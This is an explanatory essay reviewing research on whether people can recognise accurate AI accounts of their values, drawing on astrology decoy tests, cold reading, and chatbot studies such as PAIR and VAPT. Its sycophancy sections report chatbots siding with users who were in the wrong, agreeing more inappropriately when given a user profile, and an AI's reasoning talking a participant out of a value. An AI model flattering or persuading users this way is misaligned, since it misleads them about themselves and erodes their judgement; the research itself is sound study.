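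Carlson also had a control group of 50 people choose among sets of profiles assembled for the first group. None of the profiles belonged to them, yet 21 of them, or 42%, chose the one that was "correct" for the original participant. The original participants had therefore done hardly better than strangers. Carlson concluded that he couldn't count their failure to recognise their horoscopes against astrology, because they had failed to recognise their questionnaire results as well. (His case against astrology rested on a separate test, in which astrologers failed to match birth charts to questionnaire results.)

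Wyman and Vyse got a different result more than twenty years later. In *Science versus the Stars* (2008), they gave 52 college students a real and a bogus horoscope, and a real and a bogus summary of their results on the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a short personality questionnaire. The bogus versions belonged to other students. The students did no better than chance with the horoscopes but picked out their own personality summaries. According to *Psychology vs Astrology* (Neuroskeptic, 2012), about 80% chose the right summary, where guessing would give 50%. If some students recognised their summary and the rest guessed, about 60% recognised it, because half of the other 40% would have guessed right.

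The students also chose the best of all four descriptions. Neuroskeptic reports that 55% chose their real personality summary, 10% chose someone else's, and 35% chose one of the horoscopes, even though the real summary was based on answers they had given three weeks earlier. The students also rated both kinds of description as highly accurate, as Forer's students would have. Only their choices between real and bogus versions showed that the personality summaries contained information about them.

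### Why the two experiments disagree

Carlson's participants chose among three profiles, while Wyman and Vyse's students chose between two, but the extra option can't explain the whole difference in results. If 60% of Carlson's participants had recognised their profile and the rest had guessed, 73% would have chosen correctly. Carlson found that 45% did, and calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than 57%.

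The materials probably mattered more. Carlson's participants had to recognise themselves in a graph of 18 scales, with names such as "capacity for status" and "communality", with the help of a written key. He listed this difficulty first among the possible reasons they failed. He also suggested that they might have avoided a correct profile because it showed something they didn't want to admit, that the inventory might not measure things people easily recognise in themselves, or that people may be unable to recognise accurate descriptions of themselves at all. Carlson's participants also typically waited eight to ten weeks for their materials, compared with three weeks in the later experiment.

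Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, argues that choosing between two profiles is easier and gives more precise results than choosing among three, and that Carlson had too few participants. Carlson also drew the decoys at random without checking that they differed from the real profile, and one astrologer who saw some of the sets complained that the profiles in them were often quite similar. Ertel defends some claims about planetary influence that most scientists reject, but these criticisms don't depend on them. Neuroskeptic raises the possibility that the 20% of Wyman and Vyse's students who chose wrongly also saw similar profiles, since students at one small college may have much the same personalities.

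An older experiment supports the idea that the choice of decoys matters. Dickson and Kelly describe a study that Greene, Harris and Macon published in 1979 using the same inventory, although Carlson wrote that neither he nor the inventory's author knew of any earlier test of whether people could recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. Each student's decoy was the reverse of their own profile, which is about as different as a decoy can be. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick the real profile. A group of 17 second-year students could not, but second-year students in a follow-up experiment could, and they were even better at recognising their aptitude test scores.

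Robert Currey, an astrologer who reviewed Wyman and Vyse's experiment, argues that their students succeeded because people easily recognise a report that repeats what they have just said about themselves. His review is partisan, but he is probably right on this point, and it is a serious problem for tests of AI. If a chatbot's account of the woman's values mentions her father's health and a job abroad, she will recognise it at once, even if it is wrong about what matters to her.

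A fair decoy test of an AI therefore needs accounts without names, events or phrases from the user's messages. Carlson similarly barred astrologers from mentioning a participant's age or star sign in their horoscopes. His use of a control group is also worth copying. If strangers shown the same accounts also tend to choose the woman's, it may simply be better written or more flattering than the others.

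The decoys should come from the same AI and be about as long and as kind as the real account. At least one should describe the average profile, to test whether the woman can recognise anything distinctive in her own account.

### The arithmetic for one user

Wyman and Vyse could draw a conclusion from one choice per student because they had 52 students. One choice reveals very little about a particular user. If the woman chose at random from four accounts, she would have a 25% chance of picking her own, so she would need to make many such choices.

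Suppose she makes 20, each among four accounts. If she is only guessing, the probability of exactly k correct choices is:

C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 20. For k = 9 it is 167,960, and the probability is .027. Adding the probabilities for 10 through 20 gives .041 for a score of 9 or more. The average score from guessing is 5.

The test must also be able to detect a user who does recognise her accounts. The table shows how often a user would reach each score by guessing, and with a true hit rate of 40% or 50%.

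| Score out of 20 | Guessing (25%) | True hit rate 40% | True hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | .102 | .584 | .868 |
| 9 or more | .041 | .404 | .748 |
| 10 or more | .014 | .245 | .588 |

She needs 9 correct choices to keep the chance of passing by guessing below the usual limit of 5%. If her true hit rate is 50%, she will reach 9 about 75% of the time and fail the other 25%, even though she can recognise her accounts. That hit rate is close to the 55% of Wyman and Vyse's students who chose their own personality summary from four descriptions. With a hit rate of 40%, she is more likely to fail than to pass. Doubling the test to 40 trials and requiring 16 correct choices would let a user with a hit rate of 50% pass about 92% of the time and a guesser less than 3%.

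The 20 trials also have to be separate pieces of evidence. If the chatbot's whole account appeared in every trial with new decoys, she would soon notice which text was repeated. Each trial needs a different part of the account, such as how she weighs money against free time, or loyalty against honesty. Writing 20 passages specific enough to tell people apart is much harder than writing one persuasive summary.

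A developer who wants to know only whether the AI's accounts are recognisable on average has an easier task. If 100 users each make one four-way choice, they would get 33 or more right less than 5% of the time by guessing, but almost always if their true hit rate were 50%. Such a result wouldn't show that the account of any particular user is right.

Even a user who scores 20 out of 20 has shown only that the accounts contain something she recognises as her own. One distinctive, correct detail in each account could be enough, even if the rest were wrong. Her picture of herself may also be mistaken. If she has always thought of herself as independent and has told the chatbot so, she will pick the account that puts independence first, whether or not she lives that way.

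## Studies of feeling understood in conversation

Forer's students read a finished description of themselves, but a chatbot bases its account of a user's values on what she says and revises it as she replies. Fortune tellers have long used conversation in much the same way to convince strangers that they know them.

### Cold reading

In cold reading, a reader persuades a client he has never met that he knows all about her personality and problems. The psychologist Ray Hyman read palms for money as a teenager and later taught the technique to his students. *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) explains how it works.

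A cold reader begins with statements that would fit almost anyone, or at least most people of the client's age and apparent means. Since most clients come about love, money or health, he mentions each and watches her eyes and movements. When she reacts, he follows up with guesses phrased as questions, which Hyman calls "fishing". A client who says yes often explains why, and the reader later retells her explanation as his own insight. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did 75% of the talking. Afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word and praised the reader for knowing so much.

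The reader changes course as soon as the client's reaction suggests that a guess is wrong. He also tells her at the start that he may not always express himself clearly, so she should translate his words into terms of her own life. If a statement doesn't fit, she assumes that she has misunderstood it. Hyman considers this instruction the most important part of the technique, because it makes the client search her memory for something that fits.

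Chatbots do something similar at each step.

| Cold reader | Chatbot |
|---|---|
| Opens with safe generalities | Opens by restating the user's message and reassuring her |
| Watches her face and body | Has her next message to go on |
| Fishes for details with questions | Asks follow-up questions |
| Retells her details as insight | Summarises what she wrote, sometimes months later |
| Drops wrong guesses or leaves her to reinterpret them | Usually apologises and offers a new account when she objects |

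Chatbots follow some of these steps more closely than others. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, analysed replies by six language models to people seeking support on Reddit. Between 95% and 100% of each model's replies paraphrased the person's post, and about 90% or more validated their feelings. Questions were rare, at least in these single replies. In the first of the two studies, which covered three models, at most 11% of each model's replies included a question.

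The replies also tended to follow one template: paraphrase and validation, then alternating advice and reassurance. Between 60% and 90% of each model's replies fit this template, compared with 40% of those by paid human writers and 6% of those by Reddit users. Raters still found the models' replies more empathic than the paid writers'. A reply can therefore sound understanding because it follows a form that hardly varies from person to person. The paraphrase varies, but it restates what the person said.

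People can feel understood by a system that doesn't understand them. Hyman describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program Doctor, a version of the early chatbot ELIZA, which looked for keywords and turned users' statements back into questions. Many users insisted that a sympathetic human was at the other end. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, people described a serious problem to a "counsellor" in another room and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor took his answers from a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant was sure that the counsellor fully understood the problem.

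The writer Baldur Bjarnason goes too far when he concludes from such similarities that chatbots seem intelligent through the same mechanism as a psychic's con. In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, he calls each reply "just a statistically plausible guess" that the user's mind makes coherent. But a chatbot can infer things that the user never stated. For example, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard* that AI was better than people at detecting emotions.

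A cold reader can also make real inferences. Hyman retells the story of a client who wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader correctly inferred that she was a recent widow who had run out of money and taken a job that kept her on her feet. The reader also guessed that she wanted to remarry but felt guilty about doing it so soon, and told her to go ahead, as she had hoped. She would probably have been both impressed by the inference and pleased by the advice, so we can't tell from her satisfaction how much each contributed.

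Neither a chatbot nor a cold reader needs to intend any deception. Hyman came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so satisfied. Then, at a friend's suggestion, he told some of them the opposite of what their palms indicated, and those readings were just as successful.

A more useful difference is that chatbots keep a transcript. Unlike the tea-leaf reader's client, a chatbot user can scroll back to check whether an insight began as her own remark. This is harder when the chatbot draws on a year of conversations.

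### Perceived responsiveness

Psychologists often measure the feeling of being understood as part of perceived responsiveness, the sense that someone understands, validates and cares about you. In a typical questionnaire, participants rate how much a chatbot made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. They can therefore give it a high score mainly because it was kind to them.

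Tone has a large effect on these scores. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a language model that was instructed to be warm and empathetic, instructed to be factual, or left at its default. The warm version scored higher on perceived empathy, satisfaction and closeness than the other two. The researchers changed the model's manner but gave it no extra information about the participants.

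In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions led people to disclose more, and those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive. This resembles Hyman's description of fishing, although people who disclose more also give the chatbot more information to learn from.

Text shown alongside a chatbot's reply can change how empathic the reply seems. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots that displayed their "thinking" to the user. Participants rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49.1 on average when the displayed thinking was emotionally supportive, 39.2 when it emphasised expertise, and 35.2 when no thinking was displayed.

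In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants credited chatbots with understanding when the replies did more than repeat their own words. They could do so without believing that the chatbot cared about them.

### Labels and introductions

How understood people feel can depend on who they think wrote a reply as well as on what it says. Yin and colleagues varied the actual and labelled source of messages separately. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were true, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

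*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which AI wrote all the replies and the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI. People rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic. Because the labels were random, the two groups of replies were equally good on average, so the difference came from what people believed about the source.

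Labels seem to matter less when people are already talking to a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect, probably because most participants already knew this. Another banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. It slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity, but had no detectable effect on perceived responsiveness, including how understood they felt.

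Telling people about a chatbot's motives beforehand can also change how they rate it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which 310 people spent about half an hour with a mental health chatbot. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. In every group, half the participants used GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA.

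Of the participants told that the chatbot cared, 88% believed it. In the neutral group, 79% accepted what they were told, but only 44% of those told that the chatbot was malicious believed it. Participants told that it cared rated its mental health advice higher, although the software was the same.

The introduction also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in response. They may therefore have given higher ratings partly because the conversation really was better. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, which could adapt more to what people wrote.

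### The PAIR field study

None of these experiments compared how understood each person felt with how accurately the AI understood that person. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for emotions in *PAIR*. PAIR is a chatbot for everyday emotional support that uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how a user feels. Nineteen adults in the United States completed 1,093 sessions with it over 14 days.

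In each session, the participant described an event by typing or speaking. She then rated her emotional state from 1 to 9 on three scales: valence (how pleasant the feeling was), arousal (how activated she felt) and dominance (how much in control she felt). The model estimated the same three ratings from her description, but she never saw its estimates. After a short conversation that explored the event and offered some guidance, she rated her emotions again and rated, from 1 to 7, how well PAIR had understood her.

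Ratings of perceived understanding averaged 5.45. If participants had felt less understood when the model misjudged their emotions, the correlation between the size of its errors and their ratings would have been negative. Quan and colleagues calculated this correlation from ranks, and the last column of the table gives its 95% intervals.

| Scale | Model's average error (points) | Correlation of the model's estimates with self-ratings | Correlation of perceived understanding with error |
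|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 1.20 | .68 | −.165 to .150 |
| Arousal | 1.65 | .24 | −.076 to .134 |
| Dominance | 1.30 | .54 | −.052 to .256 |

The model was fairly good at judging valence and poor at judging arousal, so participants had plenty of errors to react to. Yet the intervals for the correlation between the model's error and feeling understood include zero for valence, arousal and dominance. Any negative correlation would be weak, no stronger than −.165 for valence and weaker still for the other two. Most of the interval for dominance is above zero, where people would feel better understood when the error was larger.

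Perceived understanding correlated weakly with the rise in valence over a session (.134, with an interval from .061 to .208). Feeling understood might have improved people's moods, or people whose moods had improved might have rated the chatbot more generously.

Participants also felt that PAIR came to know them. In the exit questionnaire, they rated its learning over time 5.37 out of 7 on average. PAIR's error in estimating valence fell slightly over the two weeks, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

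This study is the closest direct test of whether feeling understood is a sign of being understood accurately, but it concerned passing emotions, and people might judge an AI's grasp of their values differently. It had few participants, all aged 18 to 33 and most of them familiar with AI. Their ratings of understanding also varied little (standard deviation 0.81), which makes any correlation harder to detect.

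The most important limit is that participants never saw the estimates, so they couldn't object to them. They rated what PAIR said, which was often about why they felt as they did. Fourteen of the 19 valued its clarifying questions, and fourteen described cases where it inferred feelings, or causes of feelings, that they hadn't spelled out. But eight said it misjudged how strong their emotions were, and one said it took hers "way too extreme". A participant could therefore have been right that PAIR understood her situation even when its arousal estimate was wrong.

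The result matters most for what an AI infers about a user but doesn't show her. If the chatbot in the job-offer example stores a hidden estimate of how much the woman values security, the fact that she feels understood in conversation is poor evidence that the estimate is right.

### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

An AI can also make people feel understood by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often 11 AI models agree with people. They used 2,000 Reddit posts from people who asked whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The forum's readers had judged that all of them were. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

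Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those whose behaviour was endorsed were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

Sycophancy particularly increases the feeling of being understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, whereas those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the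 most objective advice.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned to a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those assigned to a neutral one, and the feeling grew faster. It grew even though the researchers reset the chatbots after every conversation, so neither chatbot kept any information about the participants.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss topics such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich with a version of GPT-5. They randomly told the chatbot to argue for or against, so it agreed with participants only by chance. People still found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, although they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed with them.

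Giving an AI information about a user can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited agreement, many of which contained claims that needed correction. They counted only inappropriate agreement, which excluded accepting a true claim or respecting a genuine preference. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

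The test used synthetic users, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the result complicates any comparison of a chatbot with and without memory. The woman might feel better understood because a profile of her values helps the chatbot describe her more accurately, or because it makes the chatbot more likely to tell her she is right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found evidence that people don't always reward flattery. In three large collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. However, most of these ratings concern general requests. People may find agreement more attractive when discussing their own conflicts, as Cheng and colleagues' participants were.

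The most harmful cases appear to be rare in deployed chatbots. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. They estimate that about one in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up about 40% of use and posed minimal risk, so the risk was concentrated in more personal subjects. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their views, so a developer who looked for these among poorly rated conversations would miss many of them.

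### Is feeling understood worth having anyway?

People may reasonably want to feel understood, even by a system that is sometimes wrong about them. PAIR's participants tended to feel better after a session, especially if they had started it in a bad mood, but the study had no comparison group, so some of them might have felt better anyway. Nine participants valued a listener that was always available and to which they owed nothing in return. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which people benefited from disclosing their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

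The benefits may not extend far beyond the conversation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't feel more understood by other people or become more intellectually humble than those who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

A better argument for the feeling is that it could help the AI understand the person more accurately. Someone who feels understood may disclose more, which gives the AI more evidence about her values, and may bother to correct its mistakes. Some of PAIR's participants saw their corrections take effect. One said the AI's language became calmer after she told it that it was exaggerating her emotions.

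But feeling understood can also remove the reason to correct anything. PAIR prompted participants for a correction only when they rated its understanding at 4 or below, so it didn't prompt anyone who rated a misreading at 6. Participants also wrote about 3% less per day when describing events, partly because they had learned to be brief and partly because some lost interest. Nine of the 19 said that their corrections didn't last or that they eventually stopped making them.

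## Studies of people judging an AI's account of their values

PAIR's participants said how well the chatbot understood them without seeing its estimates of their emotions. Other researchers have shown people what an AI concluded about them and asked whether it was right. Participants in these studies mostly approved of the AI's conclusions, but few of the studies tested whether they would also have approved of a generic account or a wrong one.

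### The VAPT study

Yun and colleagues built VAPT, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, for the most detailed of these studies. They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through personal and professional networks. Participants filled in the PVQ-RR, Schwartz's values questionnaire, and chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that played a friend. Day's instructions called for casual conversation and didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on subjects from computer games to burnout.

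In a two-hour interview, each participant then judged three things that AI models had made from these chats. The first was a graph of the topics they had discussed, about 110 per person. It grouped the topics under six areas of life, such as work and people, and coloured each topic by how positively the participant had spoken about it. Clicking on a topic showed the messages it was drawn from.

Participants then rated answers that an AI had written in their name to five questions. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about community and individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three, as questions they would ask to decide whether someone could be a friend. For each question, participants read four unlabelled answers and rated how much each was like them, on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6. One answer was based on the chats, one on the participant's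 questionnaire scores alone, and one on random values. The fourth expressed the opposite of what the AI took to be the participant's views.

The last part used charts of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had read the chats and answered all 57 questionnaire items as it thought the participant would. Participants compared three pairs of unlabelled charts: their own questionnaire results with an inverted version, the AI's chart with an inverted version, and their own results with the AI's chart. Afterwards they could read the AI's reason for each of its 57 answers.

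Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the graph accurately represented their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values, though only seven thought AI can have them.

Neither verdict is strong evidence of accuracy. The graph listed what participants had talked about, next to their own words, so they were partly confirming a summary of their conversations. One woman said the topics under "people" were all correct, but she also pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, an impression based on the chats would be about her job. The second verdict concerns AI in general, and participants gave it after a long session of reading about themselves. Forer's students similarly judged his questionnaire by the sketch he gave them.

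### How closely the AI matched the questionnaire

The AI gave the same answer as the participant on 30.1% of the questionnaire items and came within one point on 63.6%. The rank correlation between its value scores and the participants' own was about .58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Two people choosing numbers from 1 to 6 at random would choose the same number 16.7% of the time and be within one point of each other 44.4% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs). The AI did better than this, but random guessing is easy to beat. An AI that answered 4 to every item would be within one point of every answer of 3, 4 or 5, which is half of all answers if people chose at random and more if their answers clustered around 4.

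A better comparison would be with the average profile, because people's priorities are so alike. Yun and colleagues compared the charts with each other and with inverted charts, and the written answers with opposite and random ones, but report no comparison with an average profile. We can't tell how much of the .58 came from a month of messages and how much from guesses the AI could have made about any student or young professional. Such guesses could account for much of it, as they did in Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins.

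The researchers could fill this gap without new participants. They could calculate the distinctive accuracy of the AI's charts. They could also compare the AI's chart of each participant with the other participants' questionnaires. If the chart fitted those almost as well as the participant's own, the AI had mostly described young people in general.

The weighted kappa that Yun and colleagues calculated for each value does give some idea of the answer. It is 1 if the AI's answers agree perfectly with the participants', and 0 if they agree only as well as they would if they were shuffled at random among the participants. Because each value has its own kappa, an AI can't raise it by always rating kindness above power, as most people do.

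| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Caring for the people close to one | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 |
| Power through money and resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |
| Mean of all 19 values | 30.1% | 63.6% | .25 |

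The mean kappa of .25 suggests that the AI learned something about individuals, but much less than the 63.6% might suggest. On freedom of thought, the AI came within one point three times out of four, yet its kappa was almost zero. Probably both the AI and nearly all participants rated this value highly, so they could agree even if the AI didn't know who cared about it more. The questionnaire may also be partly responsible for the low kappa, since participants' answers to its three items on freedom of thought were barely consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of .18).

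The AI also tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and to underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it learned this tendency from its training data. Errors in the same direction for many people suggest that the AI was filling gaps in what it knew about them with a stereotype. One participant noticed that, on subjects he had never discussed with Day, the AI seemed to assume he cared most about technology and mathematics.

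### How well participants told the answers apart

The ratings of AI-written answers are more informative than the general verdicts, because participants rated good and bad answers without knowing which was which. We can use them to estimate how often a participant would rate the answer based on their chats above each of the others. If the ratings follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the probability is:

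probability that A gets a higher rating than B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

Here SD is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. On the questions participants had written themselves, the mean rating was 4.83 (SD 1.25) for the chat-based answers and 2.27 (SD 1.36) for the opposite answers. The difference of 2.56, divided by 1.85 (the square root of the sum of the squared SDs), is 1.39, and 92% of the bell curve lies below that.

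| Answer compared with the chat-based one | Mean rating (SD) | Chance that the chat-based one gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite views | 2.27 (1.36) | 92% |
| Random values | 3.70 (1.42) | 72% |
| Questionnaire scores only | 4.62 (1.22) | 55% |

These percentages are rough because ratings are whole numbers, which makes ties common, and because each participant rated all four answers. If some participants were generous to every answer and others were strict, the real percentages for the first two comparisons would be higher.

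Participants were good at rejecting the opposite of their views but clearly worse at rejecting someone else's values chosen at random. An AI that misunderstands a user is more likely to exaggerate one value or put two in the wrong order than to get everything backwards, and such errors are probably harder to spot than a random profile. The 55% figure doesn't directly measure whether people can spot them, because the questionnaire-based answers may have been as accurate as the chat-based ones. But participants found answers based on a month of conversation hardly more like themselves than answers based on 19 questionnaire scores. On the question about wealth, the questionnaire-based answers scored slightly higher (4.85 versus 4.80).

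Some participants liked the random answers for the same reason people like Barnum statements. Two of them said these answers were nice, or general enough to cover any kind of value. Even opposite answers were sometimes rated highly. One man gave both the chat-based answer and the opposite answer a 6 because he didn't think they contradicted each other.

### Opinions, style and familiar details

Yun and colleagues let the ratings cover both opinion and style, because people in their pilot tests judged the two together. They acknowledge that an answer could therefore get a high rating for sounding like the participant while misrepresenting the participant's values.

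The answers often differed in style. In one example, the chat-based answer on community and freedom begins "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite answer uses phrases like "I would posit". Someone who texts casually could reject the opposite answer for its wording, without considering what it says about freedom.

The chat-based answers could also mention things that participants had told Day. One woman said that references to national parks and her fear of heights made an answer feel personal, and another recognised her exact words. These details show that the AI had read the chats, but not that it had understood the participants' values, since people with very different values can share a fear of heights.

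A third example involves a factual error. One participant's own question was "What is your MBTI?", referring to a popular personality test that sorts people into 16 types. The chat-based answer was INFJ, an introverted type. She is an extravert, but she gave the answer a 6 and thought the mistake was fair, since Day knew her only from a chatroom. Her rating seems to reflect how reasonable the guess was or how much it sounded like her, so a developer who saw only the 6 would have recorded the wrong answer as correct.

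### Five people who preferred the AI's chart

When participants compared their questionnaire chart with the AI's, 15 said the questionnaire chart better represented their values and five chose the AI's. If all 20 had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked the questionnaire chart only about 2% of the time. So at least some participants could tell a chart based on their own answers from one based on the AI's guesses. They chose before reading the AI's reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced them.

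The five who chose the AI's chart may have been right. One woman realised she had misread some questionnaire items, including ones on leadership that the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that Korean respondents like her tend to pick middle answers, and that she would answer in a more opinionated way if she took the questionnaire again. A man found that the AI did best on items where he had felt his answer depended on the situation.

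These are good reasons to doubt the questionnaire, but they don't establish that the AI was more accurate. Participants gave all three explanations after seeing the AI's answers, and people can usually find a reason why an earlier answer was careless. The researchers could have tested this by clarifying the items and asking participants to retake the questionnaire without showing them the AI's answers.

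### Self-discovery or persuasion

The AI's reasons led some participants to doubt their own answers. One doctoral student had given a 5 to the item about wanting his country to be secure and stable. The AI, answering as him, gave it a 2 and explained that this was "not really something I think about". Its only basis was that the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

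He may have learned something about himself. It is easy to agree on a questionnaire that national security matters, and a month of casual conversation might give a better idea of what really concerns someone. He seemed open to this view, saying that people can answer surveys in a way that makes them feel better and that the AI might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want".

But the AI may have talked him out of a value he holds. Day never had a reason to ask about national security, and he sent only 70 messages, fewer than any other participant. People who live in a stable country seldom think about or discuss its stability, but they may still care about it. Yun and colleagues treat the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In a later paper, they write that several participants noticed this bias in themselves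 as it was happening.

Participants rejected some of the AI's reasoning. The AI gave one man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had eaten a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself a 5, and he laughed at the argument. Another man enjoyed provoking reactions from Day, and he disagreed when the AI concluded from this that he wanted power over people. A woman had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, so the AI gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had given herself a 3, and said she didn't really care what others thought of her.

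In all three cases, the AI cited something the participants had said or done, and they could judge whether it supported the conclusion. The doctoral student had nothing to check, because the AI's evidence was his silence. This may be why the AI's reason was so hard to resist, but there are too few cases to be sure.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The AI would write one fluent argument that a participant cares little about national security and another that he cares a lot, and the researchers would show him one at random. If people's views of their own values mostly shifted towards whichever argument they read, the AI would be persuading them. If their views shifted only towards the argument that better fitted other evidence about them, that would support self-discovery. Research on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, gives some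 reason to expect persuasion.

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers shouldn't count a revised answer as a success for the AI. If the doctoral student retook the questionnaire and gave national security a 2, his answers would match the AI's better, even though the AI would have learned nothing more about him. The same concern applies to the 13 participants who ended up convinced that AI can understand human values, because they said so after reading the AI's reasons.

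### The moral graph study

An older and much larger study had similarly favourable results. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted to collect the public's values so that developers could use them to train AI models. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and told a chatbot based on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when replying.

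The chatbot asked participants about their past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then wrote each participant a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well.

This is good evidence that people found the interview satisfactory, but it doesn't show how well they would detect a wrong card. Participants could change a card they disliked, so the high ratings are partly a result of the procedure. The researchers also ran two comparison studies in which people voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and participants rated the interviews higher. These studies compared two ways of consulting people and didn't test whether people can recognise their own values.

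One part of the procedure came closer to such a test. When a new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead, which came from someone else's interview. This reduced the cards to 85, and 95% of participants felt that their shared card represented them well. They may have been right, because the system had looked for a card with the same meaning. We would learn more from their approval if some had received a card that expressed a different value.

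In one transcript from the study, a woman approved a card on a condition that nearly reversed its meaning. She opposed abortion on religious grounds, and under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She replied "Yes exactly", but added that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only her own conversations. She still objected, and it asked again. She said "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, although the card as written would support people of every faith.

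To build the "moral graph", participants also read stories by GPT-4 in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each participant later saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their card's placement was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues caution that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. As with the doctoral student, the AI that helped people express their values also supplied arguments for changing them.

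### Newer studies with better controls

Three studies from 2026 fix some of these problems, though none had more than 20 participants. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) included the kind of generic comparison that VAPT lacks, but it covered how people communicate at work rather than what they value. The system read the meeting transcripts and group chats of 20 people at one organisation, then scored each person on statements from a standard questionnaire about communication style, such as "I always have a lot to say".

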